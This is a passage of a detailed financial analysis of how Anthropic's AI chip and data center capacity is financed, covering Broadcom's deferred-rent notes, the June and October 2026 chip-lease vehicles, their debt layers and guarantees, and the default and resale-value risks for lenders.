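The dilution depends on the conversion price. At the IPO price of $83, for example, $42 billion of notes would convert into 506 million shares, or just under 4% of the enlarged company. At $22, roughly the share price implied by the $350 billion valuation at which Amazon invested in April, soon after Broadcom signed, they would convert into about 1.9 billion shares, or nearly 13%. Those shares would be worth about $158 billion at $83 each, so Anthropic's other shareholders would have given up far more than the value of the deferred rent. A conversion price close to the market price when Anthropic issues each note would be more usual for a listed company and would dilute them much less.

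Capitalized interest could increase the stake further. If the interest on Broadcom's notes converts along with the original sum, and the conversion price is fixed, each note will convert into about 9.3% more shares for every year it remains outstanding.

Anthropic also blacked out the price of each pod, a large group of linked chips. US securities rules let a company leave out contract details that it treats as confidential and that are not material to an investor's decision. Without the price per pod, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is paying Broadcom a normal rent or one that includes an extra charge for the credit.

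### Why Broadcom may bring in a financing partner

Broadcom has the right to name a financing partner for the arrangement. The partner would presumably take over the notes and pay Broadcom the rent in cash, and Anthropic would then owe the partner.

Broadcom has a reason to want this option, because it must pay its own suppliers long before it has collected five years of rent. On 3 May 2026, it had $128.1 billion of purchase commitments, mainly for inventory, with $55.2 billion falling in its 2027 financial year and $72.9 billion in 2028. These purchases are for all its customers, but they fall in the period when Broadcom is due to start delivering Anthropic's equipment. Broadcom's operations brought in $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended that day, so $42 billion equals a year of cash at that rate. If Anthropic paid all the rent in notes from the start, Broadcom would receive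 no cash from the lease for a year and a half.

Broadcom did not include the $42 billion in its contractual commitments in that report, five weeks after the agreement took effect. The omission is understandable, because accepting a note never requires Broadcom to pay anything. But shareholders could not see from the table that Broadcom might have to wait years for so much rent.

### The restricted account and the risk of default

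The arrangement began in April 2026, when Anthropic deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, months before it was due to receive any of the equipment. Like a tenant's security deposit, the account gives Broadcom some protection if Anthropic fails to meet its obligations, and Anthropic cannot use the money for its business. Anthropic may have to add more cash in certain circumstances. If it had to do so while its finances were weakening, the deposits would use up some of the money that the notes were supposed to save.

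A default would be far more costly. According to KSL, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately. A payment default is a failure to pay on time. A performance default is a failure to do something else the contract requires, so a company with plenty of cash can still commit one.

If Anthropic defaulted after two years of even payments, it would still have three-fifths of the rent left to pay, or about $75 billion. Without a default, it would pay this over the next three years, at $6.3 billion a quarter. After a default, Broadcom might demand much of it at once.

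The same defaults could also limit Anthropic's use of the $42 billion, which might leave it unable to pay with notes. It would then need cash for rent it had planned to defer, just as the rest of the rent came due. The 13% interest rate for a Breach Period implies that Broadcom will still accept notes after some breaches, so the limit probably applies to more serious ones.

The credit is therefore best suited to a cash shortage that Anthropic sees coming. If it expected to be short for two or three quarters, it could issue notes in place of rent, but the notes might no longer be available once it had missed a payment. Investors who treat the $42 billion as an emergency reserve overestimate how much protection it gives.

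Broadcom would have reasons to be lenient. Demanding $75 billion could bankrupt Anthropic, which would already owe Broadcom billions on earlier notes. Broadcom would also have many specialized chips to lease to someone else. It might do better to use the threat of that demand to get a higher rent, more collateral or a larger stake. Anthropic would probably have to accept.

### Broadcom as supplier and lender

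Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as both hardware supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could make it harder for Anthropic to obtain enough capacity.

Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender could conflict. A higher rent would benefit Broadcom as a supplier, and if Anthropic paid it in notes, Broadcom would also earn 9% interest on the increase. If Anthropic's finances weakened, Broadcom might want to deliver less equipment to limit how much Anthropic owed it, even if Anthropic needed that equipment to increase its sales. Broadcom also has other customers for its limited output, and it may prefer buyers who pay in cash. It is developing custom chips with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, in a 10-gigawatt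 program.

Anthropic cannot easily replace Broadcom for this capacity, because Broadcom turns Google's designs into working chips. Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, but moving this much work to them would take time, and it would still owe the rent on the equipment already in place.

The main restraint on Broadcom is the business it would lose if Anthropic failed. KSL reported that Anthropic is likely to become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated in the spring that Anthropic would bring Broadcom $21 billion in AI revenue in 2026 and twice that in 2027. The 2027 estimate is more than a third of the $115 billion in AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for its 2027 financial year. Critics of the AI boom regard such lending by a supplier to its customer as circular.

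Because of this dependence, Broadcom is unlikely to deliberately harm Anthropic while the business is growing. The conflict matters more in a downturn, when Broadcom could decide that recovering its money is worth more than keeping Anthropic as a customer.

### No notes so far, and a vehicle that may reduce the need for them

Anthropic did not expect to issue any of these notes before its IPO, and it has probably issued none since. Deliveries under the capacity agreement are due to start in 2027, and until the equipment arrives there should be no rent for the notes to cover.

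By then, other lenders may have paid for much of the equipment. In October, a group of banks and Blackstone committed $63 billion to a special-purpose vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom is guaranteeing part of the chips' value. The vehicle is part of the capacity agreement Broadcom had already announced, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). The notes and the vehicle are therefore two ways to finance equipment from the same deal.

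When Anthropic pays with notes, Broadcom provides the equipment and waits years for its money. When the vehicle buys the chips, Broadcom receives the purchase price from the vehicle's lenders and loses money later only if its guarantee is called on. The vehicle is therefore better for Broadcom, which has $128 billion of its own purchases to pay for.

The vehicle probably means that Anthropic will pay more of its rent in cash, because the notes cover only fees owed to Broadcom and the vehicle will need regular income to repay its lenders. As such vehicles own more equipment, Anthropic will probably be able to defer less rent. But Broadcom's commitment was still the full $42 billion when Anthropic went public, so the vehicle has not formally replaced the notes.

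Press reports put the vehicle's senior debt at $42 billion as well, but that is a separate sum, which the vehicle will borrow in cash from outside lenders. Under the note agreement, Anthropic itself would owe $42 billion to Broadcom or its financing partner.

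## The $35 billion chip lease of June 2026 and its data centers

AI XPV Platform, a smaller vehicle that preceded the October one, owns racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced the deal on 9 June 2026. Apollo (2026) called it the "largest private financing ever executed". In a private financing, lenders negotiate directly with the borrower instead of buying bonds in a public sale. The announced $35 billion is rounded. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion, and the vehicle's owner put in about $0.8 billion.

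Broadcom (2026) also uses the name AI XPV Platform for a wider program, through which it hopes to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers through 2028. The June deal pays for a little over one gigawatt. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion.

### How the money reaches the chips and returns to the lenders

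Broadcom had already agreed to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years when, on 8 June, it arranged for Apollo to take over the purchase agreements and leases. Broadcom disclosed this in its next quarterly report but called Anthropic only "a customer". Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* identifies Google as the seller of the hardware. Broadcom also profits from the sale because it supplies the chips in the racks.

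The lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, averaging $2.2 billion a stage. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. If Anthropic defaulted with half the racks in place, the lenders would have paid out only about half the money. Epoch AI expected the vehicle to have received around $24 billion by summer 2027.

Anthropic's rent has to cover interest and repayment of the debt, so the size of the debt roughly indicates the rent. At an average interest rate of 6%, repaying $34.5 billion in equal quarterly payments over five years would cost about $2.0 billion a quarter, or $40 billion in all. The quarterly payment would be about 12% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 level. The true rent could be higher, because the owner wants a profit, or lower, because the lenders also count on the racks having some value when the lease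 ends.

### Three layers of debt

The interest in the table assumes that Treasury bonds yield 4% and that the vehicle has drawn all the money and repaid none of it.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Interest in a full year | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | $0.30 billion | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | $1.38 billion | Yes |
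| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | $0.38 billion | No |
| Total | $34.5 billion | about 6.0% | $2.06 billion | |

Banks bought the A1 notes. The A2 notes went to institutions such as Athene, Apollo's insurance company, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Insurers like high-quality debt with steady payments because they have to pay customers many years from now. By early June, other institutions had taken about half of the debt.

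Both senior layers have private credit ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, according to a Financial Times report cited in 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*. These ratings depend more on Broadcom's finances than on Anthropic's. Buyers of the B notes, which the agency KBRA has rated separately, must rely on Anthropic's rent and on what the racks would sell for.

The two Chinese reports give different prices for the B notes. 董 says they sold at face value, and 李 says they sold at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. A discount would have been small for a deal of this size, costing the vehicle $45 million to $90 million and raising the buyers' annual return by less than a percentage point.

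Atlas SP Partners, another Apollo business, supplied the $800 million of equity and owns the vehicle. The equity is only 2.3% of the money invested, so a small loss would wipe it out. Apollo would bear that loss first as the owner, but its insurance company is a senior lender and would be among the first repaid.

### What Broadcom's backing is worth

The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year, which Anthropic would presumably have paid through higher rent. The annual saving shrinks as the vehicle repays its debt. With equal quarterly repayments over five years, the total saving would be about $1.7 billion, or 4% of the estimated $40 billion of rent.

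Even that overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the vehicle also repays the A2 lenders before the B lenders. Without Broadcom, the A2 lenders would still lose nothing until losses had used up the owner's $0.8 billion and the B lenders' $4.5 billion, together 15% of all the money invested, so they would accept less than 8.5%. If they had asked for 7%, for example, Broadcom's backing would be worth 1.25 points, or $300 million a year, and the other $360 million would come from being repaid first. Epoch AI therefore treats the 2.75 points as an upper limit.

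The $660 million also leaves out the interest that Broadcom's backing saves on the A1 notes. With Treasury yields at 4%, the A1 notes pay 3.5 percentage points less than the B notes, or $210 million a year. That figure has the same flaw as the $660 million, because the A1 lenders are also ahead of the B lenders in line for repayment.

Broadcom's backing probably helped Anthropic more by increasing the amount it could borrow than by lowering its interest rate. Only 13% of the debt came from investors who lent without Broadcom's support. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have borrowed another $30 billion without that support, even at 8.5%. Many insurers could not have bought the notes if the rating had fallen below investment grade.

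Morgan Stanley, which advised Broadcom, had arranged similar protection for lenders to Hyperion, a data center for Meta in Louisiana. Meta promised to make up part of any fall in the property's value, and the project's bonds traded at about the same level as Meta's own. Anthropic has a much shorter financial record than Meta, so its promise would have reassured lenders less, and they received one from Broadcom instead.

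### Who gets paid after a default

If Anthropic stopped paying rent and did not catch up within a set period, Broadcom could take over the lease. It would then pay the rent and could look for another company to use the racks. Alternatively, it could arrange a sale of the racks. The A1 and A2 lenders would be repaid first from the proceeds, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall. The B lenders would receive only what remained of the proceeds once the A1 and A2 lenders had been repaid in full, and the owner would come last.

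Broadcom's liability is capped at $29 billion, although it backs $30 billion of notes. Its exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays rent. The cap is probably lower than the face value of the notes because Anthropic will have paid for some of the early racks before the last ones arrive. Before Broadcom disclosed the cap, press reports had put it at $30 billion to $31 billion.

The next table assumes a default at the peak, with $29 billion owed to the senior lenders and $4.5 billion to the B lenders. It ignores unpaid interest and the cost of the sale.

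| Sale price of the racks | Senior lenders receive from the sale | Broadcom pays them | B lenders receive | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion | $29 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $31 billion | $29 billion | nothing | $2 billion | nothing |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $9 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $19 billion | nothing | nothing |

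The B lenders would lose everything if the racks sold for 13% less than the total debt. Broadcom would bear any losses beyond that. The senior lenders would lose money only if Broadcom could not pay.

Broadcom would owe the full $29 billion only if the racks were worthless. Cape Fear Advisors explains that accounting rules require a guarantor to disclose the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover. The likely loss depends on the price of used TPUs, and none of the companies has estimated that in its filings.

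Taking over the lease would strain Broadcom's cash less than a bad sale. On 3 May, Broadcom had $19.6 billion in cash and could borrow another $7.5 billion under its credit line, which together came to slightly less than its maximum exposure. It could manage the rent of about $2 billion a quarter, roughly a fifth of the cash its operations were bringing in. But Broadcom would need someone to use the racks, and Google, which runs its own services on TPUs, is the obvious candidate.

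Broadcom warned its shareholders that such guarantees could reduce its "financial and business flexibility". If it backed the whole 20-gigawatt program in the same proportion, its maximum exposures would add up to as much as $580 billion. They would not all peak at once, because Anthropic and other tenants would be paying off the early leases while later racks arrived, but Broadcom would probably still need other companies to share the risk.

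### Why the debt is not on Anthropic's balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a company must include a vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's financial results and stands to bear significant losses or receive significant gains from them. Anthropic uses the racks and pays rent, but Atlas SP owns the vehicle and takes the first loss, and Broadcom has a say in what happens to the racks after a default. The companies designed the deal so that the vehicle, not Anthropic, would carry the debt.

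Anthropic must still record a lease liability when each batch of racks comes into use. The liability equals the present value of the rent, which is the sum of the future payments, each discounted for the time until it is due. Anthropic also records an asset of about the same size for its right to use the racks. The estimated rent of $2.0 billion a quarter has a present value of $34.5 billion at 6% interest, or about $32 billion at the 9% that Anthropic would pay on its notes to Broadcom. Once all the racks are running, Anthropic's lease liability will therefore be almost as large as the vehicle's debt.

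Park (2026), in *Anthropic SPVs Stack $71 Billion in Chip-Lease Debt in 60 Days*, describes the hardware as entirely off Anthropic's balance sheet. That is true of the vehicle's loans but misleading about how much Anthropic will owe. Until the racks arrive, Anthropic's obligation appears only in the notes to its accounts, among the leases that have not begun. Global Data Center Hub reports that these leases start between 2026 and 2028.

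The lenders lent to the vehicle, so they have a claim on its racks and rental income, and the senior lenders also have Broadcom's promise. Anthropic owes the vehicle rent but does not owe the lenders their principal. This may protect Anthropic less than it seems, because certain defaults could make much of its remaining rent due at once.

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, outsiders had to piece the deal together from other companies' filings. Broadcom gave the size of its guarantee without naming the customer. Google included its TPU sales in a $462.3 billion backlog of cloud contracts, also without naming buyers. Apollo and its insurance company report such notes by type of security, so Anthropic's name doesn't have to appear there either. Cape Fear Advisors found that all these companies had followed the disclosure rules.

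### One deal counted twice

Park reached $71 billion by adding the $35 billion June deal to a second deal of $36 billion. According to Park, Bloomberg reported early talks on the second deal in August, with the chips going to data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

Park almost certainly counted the June loan twice, once at its planned size and once at its final size. The details match the deal as it stood before closing. At the start of June, Augment described the Apollo and Blackstone loan as roughly $36 billion and listed the same four states. It reported layers of $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion, which differ from the final ones only by $1 billion in the A2 notes. Wallstreetcn had also reported $36 billion on 29 May.

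Blackstone may have been discussing another loan in August, since it helped finance the October vehicle. But KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reports that the October deal was far larger than $36 billion. Such vehicles therefore totaled about $35 billion in August and about $98 billion by the end of October.

### Five data centers and Google's backing

The racks also need buildings with enough power and cooling, and Anthropic has arranged for other companies to borrow the money for these too. Its usual approach, according to its prospectus, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." An accelerator is a chip for AI work, such as a TPU. Preparing a building takes longer than installing the chips, so Anthropic can wait to choose the chips until the building is nearly ready.

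Epoch AI identified five sites that developers are building for Anthropic's use. A site's critical IT load is the power available to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building systems.

| Site | Developer | Critical IT load | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
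| Abernathy | a Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

Lake Mariner is in New York, Barber Lake and Abernathy are in Texas, and River Bend is in Louisiana. These are three of the four states in Park's supposed second deal, which is further evidence that that deal was the June one.

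The debt per megawatt varies a good deal and is not a reliable guide to what each building cost, because a developer that invests more of its own money needs to borrow less. The chips are much more expensive than the buildings. Even if the June racks used all 1.43 gigawatts, their debt would come to $24 billion a gigawatt, more than twice the figure for the buildings.

Each site has its own project company, which borrows from investors, builds the data center and rents it to Fluidstack, a company that develops and runs data centers. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running the equipment. Using several developers lets Anthropic get capacity faster because each already has land, permits and a large power connection, which can take years to secure.

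Google supports the debt by promising to cover part of the investors' loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Broadcom's guarantee applies if Anthropic defaults. An Anthropic default could also lead Fluidstack to default, because Fluidstack would lose the income it needs to pay its own rent on these buildings. Both guarantees could then come into use at about the same time.

### Lake Mariner

TeraWulf's project companies at Lake Mariner borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, so the interest is $248 million a year. Fluidstack begins paying rent as TeraWulf hands over each building. The first lease lasts ten years, and Fluidstack can extend it twice, by five years each time.

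If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or it can end the lease with a payment that goes toward the debt. Google could use the space, since it runs large data centers. In return for its backing, it received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf, so it can gain if the project succeeds, in addition to whatever it earns from the TPUs inside.

Lake Mariner's lenders receive two percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders, although a large technology company backs both loans. One likely reason is that Lake Mariner's lenders provided money before construction began, while the A2 lenders pay for racks as they arrive. Google's backing for each Lake Mariner lease takes effect only when that lease starts. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to pay to finish the buildings. Google's backing also has conditions and limits, so the lenders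 bear some risk even after the tenant moves in. Epoch AI could not calculate how much interest the backing saves, because Lake Mariner has no similar layer of debt without it.

The building lease lasts twice as long as the chip lease. After five years, Anthropic could keep using the old TPUs on new terms or replace them with newer chips, which would need separate financing. If it did neither, Fluidstack would still owe about five years of rent, with Google still backing part of it.

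Anthropic has also agreed to rent from TeraWulf directly rather than through Fluidstack. Cape Fear Advisors reports that TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease in Hawesville, Kentucky, worth about $19 billion, or $950 million a year. TeraWulf expects "an investment-grade credit" to support Anthropic's payments but has not named the company that will provide it. In at least one case, Anthropic is itself the guarantor. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic has promised to cover up to $500 million under a US data center provider's contract to buy electricity.

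## The $63 billion chip lease of October 2026

News of a second chip-financing vehicle, nearly twice the size of the June one, came out on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy TPUs and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom expects deliveries to start in 2027.

The vehicle will probably own about half of the equipment in the 3.5-gigawatt deal that Broadcom announced in April. At the price of the June racks, about $34.5 billion a gigawatt, $63 billion buys 1.8 gigawatts. The rent also suggests a share of about half, since Anthropic owes $125.2 billion before interest, about twice what the vehicle will spend. *Wall Street’s New $63 Billion AI Deal Reveals a Risk* (Duprey, 2026) cites a higher figure from Anthropic's prospectus, $161.2 billion for five-year equipment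 leases with Broadcom. The extra $36 billion is close to the size of the June deal, so the higher figure probably includes that deal.

That leaves about $62 billion of equipment for someone else to finance. Broadcom could finance part of it by accepting notes instead of rent, and other financing vehicles could follow.

### From talks of $100 billion to a deal of $63 billion

In August, Broadcom was discussing more than $60 billion of debt, and possibly as much as $100 billion, with lenders including Apollo and Blackstone, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). By early October the plan had shrunk to $60 billion. Blackstone would lead the junior part, lending $9 billion from its own funds and finding other investors for the rest, according to *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (EconoTimes, 2026).

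| | Senior debt | Junior debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks reported on 20 August | $60 billion to $70 billion | about $30 billion | up to $100 billion |
| Plan reported on 2 October | $42 billion | $18 billion | $60 billion |
| Deal announced on 26 October | about $43.5 billion | up to $19.5 billion | $63 billion |

The total fell by about a third, but the junior share stayed close to 30%. The final deal is for Anthropic alone, while the two earlier plans also covered other companies. Wallstreetcn reported on 8 October that Broadcom was planning to raise $30 billion of debt for OpenAI, so Broadcom may have split the original package between its customers instead of dropping part of it.

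The deal nearly failed at the end. Interest rates had risen, and some banks considered withdrawing because they thought the return was too low for the risk. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the final weekend negotiating with senior bankers and persuaded them to stay by agreeing to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. The Wall Street Journal reported this, according to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*.

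The banks were nervous because investors had already bought a lot of AI debt. Companies worldwide had raised more than $455 billion for AI since the start of the year, and many banks were still trying to sell loans they had promised earlier. Morgan Stanley had roughly doubled the yield on about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data center run by Lambda, one of Anthropic's suppliers, and still found few buyers. The Journal reported that Apollo had not finished selling the debt from the June deal to other investors, but Apollo said it had sold all of it.

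The lenders did not announce how they had divided the $63 billion. Two people told Reuters, in a report published by KSL, that the senior debt was $43.5 billion. 董 gives $42 billion of senior and $18 billion of junior debt, which add up to only $60 billion and match the early October plan. The Reuters figure fits the final total better, and leaves $19.5 billion for the junior lenders and any money the vehicle's owner puts in.

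Only about half of the junior debt was committed when the deal became public. Broadcom and the lenders described Blackstone, which committed $9 billion, as the only provider of the "committed portion". Other investors will have to supply the rest, and Broadcom's guarantee does not cover them.

### What the money will cost

The lenders have not announced their interest rates. At June's rates of 5.75% for most of the senior debt and 8.5% for the junior debt, interest on the October vehicle would average 6.6%, or about $4.2 billion a year on the full $63 billion. The June average was 6.0%. October's would be higher because a larger share of the debt is junior.

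Anthropic would then pay about $3.7 billion in rent each quarter for five years, or $74.5 billion in all, assuming equal payments that repay the whole debt. The quarterly rent equals 22% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the June lease will take another 12% or so of revenue. Tan's concession on rates raises the total further, and each additional percentage point would add about $1.8 billion over the five years.

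The banks plan to pass on about half of the senior debt by selling roughly $21 billion of bonds, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. The bonds would last about five years, and the borrower would repay principal in installments. Until they sell the bonds, the banks bear the risk that interest rates rise, because they have agreed to a cap on what the vehicle pays. If investors wanted a yield one percentage point higher than the bonds offered, the banks would have to sell them at about 2.4% below face value, a loss of roughly $500 million. 董 reports that some banks might prefer to keep the loans, which would leave them with less room to lend for Anthropic's next lease.

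### How Broadcom's guarantee works

Broadcom disclosed its side of the deal to the US securities regulator on 27 October. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) notes that it used the category for new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations. The guarantee depends on two amounts. *L* is what Anthropic still owes on the lease when it defaults, and *S* is the price the equipment sells for. Broadcom pays

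0.725 × *L* − *S*

if the result is positive, and otherwise nothing. In effect, Broadcom raises the proceeds of the sale to 72.5% of what Anthropic owes.

In Shao's example, $100 is still owed and the equipment sells for $60. Broadcom's promise is worth $72.50, so Broadcom pays the $12.50 that the sale doesn't cover. The table adds a higher and a lower sale price, assuming that the vehicle owes its lenders the same $100, of which $72.50 is senior debt and $27.50 is junior.

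| Sale price | Shortfall on the $100 | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | nothing | nothing | $20 |
| $60 | $40 | $12.50 | nothing | $27.50 |
| $20 | $80 | $52.50 | nothing | $27.50 |

If the equipment sells for $80, the senior lenders get their $72.50 and the junior lenders get the remaining $7.50. At $60, the junior lenders lose everything, so if the price falls further to $20, Broadcom bears all of the additional $40 loss. If the vehicle's owner has invested its own money, that money would absorb the first part of the loss shown for the junior lenders.

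Broadcom took on a smaller share of the risk than in June, backing about 69% of the money compared with 85% then, when it backed $30 billion of notes in a vehicle worth about $35.3 billion. The lenders and owner without Broadcom's protection are providing about $19.5 billion, up from $5.3 billion in June. If Blackstone finds investors for the rest of the junior debt, Anthropic will have borrowed far more on the strength of its own business than before, though at a high price.

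The senior lenders can still lose money in two ways. First, Broadcom might be unable or unwilling to pay, which is why Andrew Giudici of KBRA told Shao that lenders have to examine the supplier's credit, how enforceable its guarantee is and how much it covers. Second, the vehicle might repay the senior lenders more slowly than Anthropic pays down the lease. Broadcom guarantees a share of the lease balance, so the senior debt is fully covered only while it is no more than 72.5% of that balance, and slower repayment would leave part of it without a guarantee.

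### Where the $43 billion maximum comes from

Broadcom estimates that its largest possible payment, once all the equipment is in place, is about $43 billion. It would owe this if the equipment were worthless, because *S* would be zero and the payment would be 0.725 × *L*. Dividing $43 billion by 0.725 gives a lease balance of about $59.3 billion.

That is $3.7 billion less than the vehicle is raising. One likely reason, as with the June cap, is that Anthropic will have paid for part of the first racks before the last ones arrive. Some of the $63 billion might also pay for fees and interest before the rent begins.

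The amount owed under the lease, *L*, must exclude future interest, which makes it closer to the unpaid principal on a loan than to the sum of the remaining rent. Rent with interest would total about $74.5 billion, and 72.5% of that is $54 billion, well above Broadcom's maximum.

The percentage also fits the senior debt, because $43.5 billion is exactly 72.5% of $60 billion, the vehicle's planned size in early October. This agrees with the announcement, in which the companies described Broadcom's support as equivalent to the first-lien portion. A first lien gives the senior lenders the first claim on the equipment.

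### Why the resale price decides who loses

A default by Anthropic would not by itself cost Broadcom anything. The lease schedule fixes how much Anthropic owes at any date, so the unknown in the formula is the resale price of the TPUs.

Both amounts fall over time as Anthropic pays down the lease and the racks age. Broadcom loses money only if the racks lose value faster than the lease balance falls. The next table covers racks that cost $100, financed entirely with debt at 6.6% interest and leased for five years with equal quarterly payments. The last three columns show what Broadcom would pay if Anthropic defaulted at that point and the racks had lost 30%, 40% or 50% of their remaining value each year.

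| Years of rent paid | Still owed | Broadcom pays if the racks sell for less than | 30% a year | 40% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83 | $60 | nothing | nothing | $10 |
| 2 | $64 | $46 | nothing | $10 | $21 |
| 3 | $44 | $32 | nothing | $10 | $19 |
| 4 | $23 | $16 | nothing | $3 | $10 |

If the racks lost 30% of their value a year, Broadcom would pay nothing at any of these dates. It would start to pay only if they lost a little over 31% a year. If they lost 50% a year and the default came after two years, Broadcom would pay $21 for every $100 of equipment, or about $13 billion on the whole vehicle, which is less than a third of the stated maximum. 董 reports that Broadcom considers a claim on the guarantee unlikely, which is reasonable on these numbers as long as the market for used TPUs is orderly.

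Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Duprey notes, that computing power it secures now may become less attractive than later alternatives, which would leave it "paying premium prices" for equipment that had lost value. Broadcom will help produce those alternatives, having agreed in April to develop Google's future generations of TPUs and to supply parts for Google's racks through as late as 2031. Each new generation Broadcom sells will tend to lower the price of the older racks it has guaranteed.

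If Anthropic defaulted soon after the last delivery, the vehicle would have about 1.8 gigawatts of equipment to sell or lease out at once. Few companies could use that much, regardless of who made the chips.

### Who else could use the racks

As Giudici warned, TPUs have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's chips. Most AI developers have written software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and can move to another set of Nvidia chips with little effort. A company that has never used TPUs would have to adapt its software first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, uses this difference as a selling point, arguing that lenders can rely on the value of Nvidia equipment because they can redeploy it from one customer to another.

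Some lenders depend on that value more than others. KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure* (2026) explains that similar equipment can carry quite different credit risks, depending on whether repayment comes mainly from a project's own cash, from the lease and the residual value, or from a company that has promised to pay. In the October vehicle, as in June, Broadcom has promised to pay only the senior lenders, so the junior lenders rely mainly on the lease and the residual value. The weaker market for TPUs is therefore mostly a problem for the junior lenders and for Broadcom.

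Demand for TPUs is spreading beyond Google. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, has named the trading firm Citadel and the US Department of Energy as TPU customers, according to Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*. Meta has also committed to renting TPUs. Kurian has said that most large AI labs use some of Google's technology, though not necessarily TPUs. Price may attract others, since Stratechery considers TPUs probably cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's CUDA software is also less of an advantage with the largest developers. Anthropic has not depended on it for years, and OpenAI is reducing its dependence, at least for running finished models.

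Much of this new demand comes from Anthropic, however. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Stratechery, estimates that Anthropic is directly buying more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. Anthropic also rents hundreds of thousands more from Google. If it defaulted, one of the biggest customers for TPUs would stop buying just as its racks came up for sale. The resale price would then depend on demand from the remaining customers, so the growth in TPU use so far is a weaker guide to that price than it seems.

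Google, the obvious candidate, might have spare TPUs of its own without Anthropic's demand. It has recently been so short of capacity that it rented some from other companies, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this was to serve very large cloud customers, and Stratechery thinks that almost certainly means Anthropic. Google would also know that the vehicle had few other bidders and could offer a low price.

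The vehicle could find smaller customers more easily, but they would be harder to serve. Citadel can rent a few TPUs through Google's cloud, where Google operates the machines. The vehicle owns racks and networking equipment, and would need a data center company to run them and rent them out in small amounts. The racks could probably stay where they were, avoiding moving costs, but the vehicle or the new user would have to pay for the space and electricity.

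### Why Broadcom offers the guarantee

Broadcom wants to sell chips to customers that cannot pay for them upfront, and Nvidia is competing for the same customers. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson sees the guarantee as Broadcom's answer to Nvidia. He told Shao that AMD, another chip company, had to support its buyers for the same reason. AMD ties some of its funding for Anthropic to the use of AMD hardware.

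In August 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI projects and help customers buy its chips (杨, *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*). The six include Apollo and Blackstone, the lenders in Broadcom's June deal. Nvidia is supporting these deals with a residual-value backstop of up to 25%, according to Stratechery.

| | Nvidia's financing partnerships | Broadcom's October guarantee |
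|---|---|---|
| Largest share the supplier backs | 25% | 72.5% |
| Most it could pay on $100 | $25 | $72.50 |
| Users of the equipment | many companies | Anthropic |

The two percentages may apply to slightly different amounts, since Broadcom's is a share of the unpaid lease, but the gap between them is wide. Lenders have good reasons to want more from Broadcom. It is harder to find another user for its chips, and the October vehicle has only one tenant, a young company with a short record of profits.

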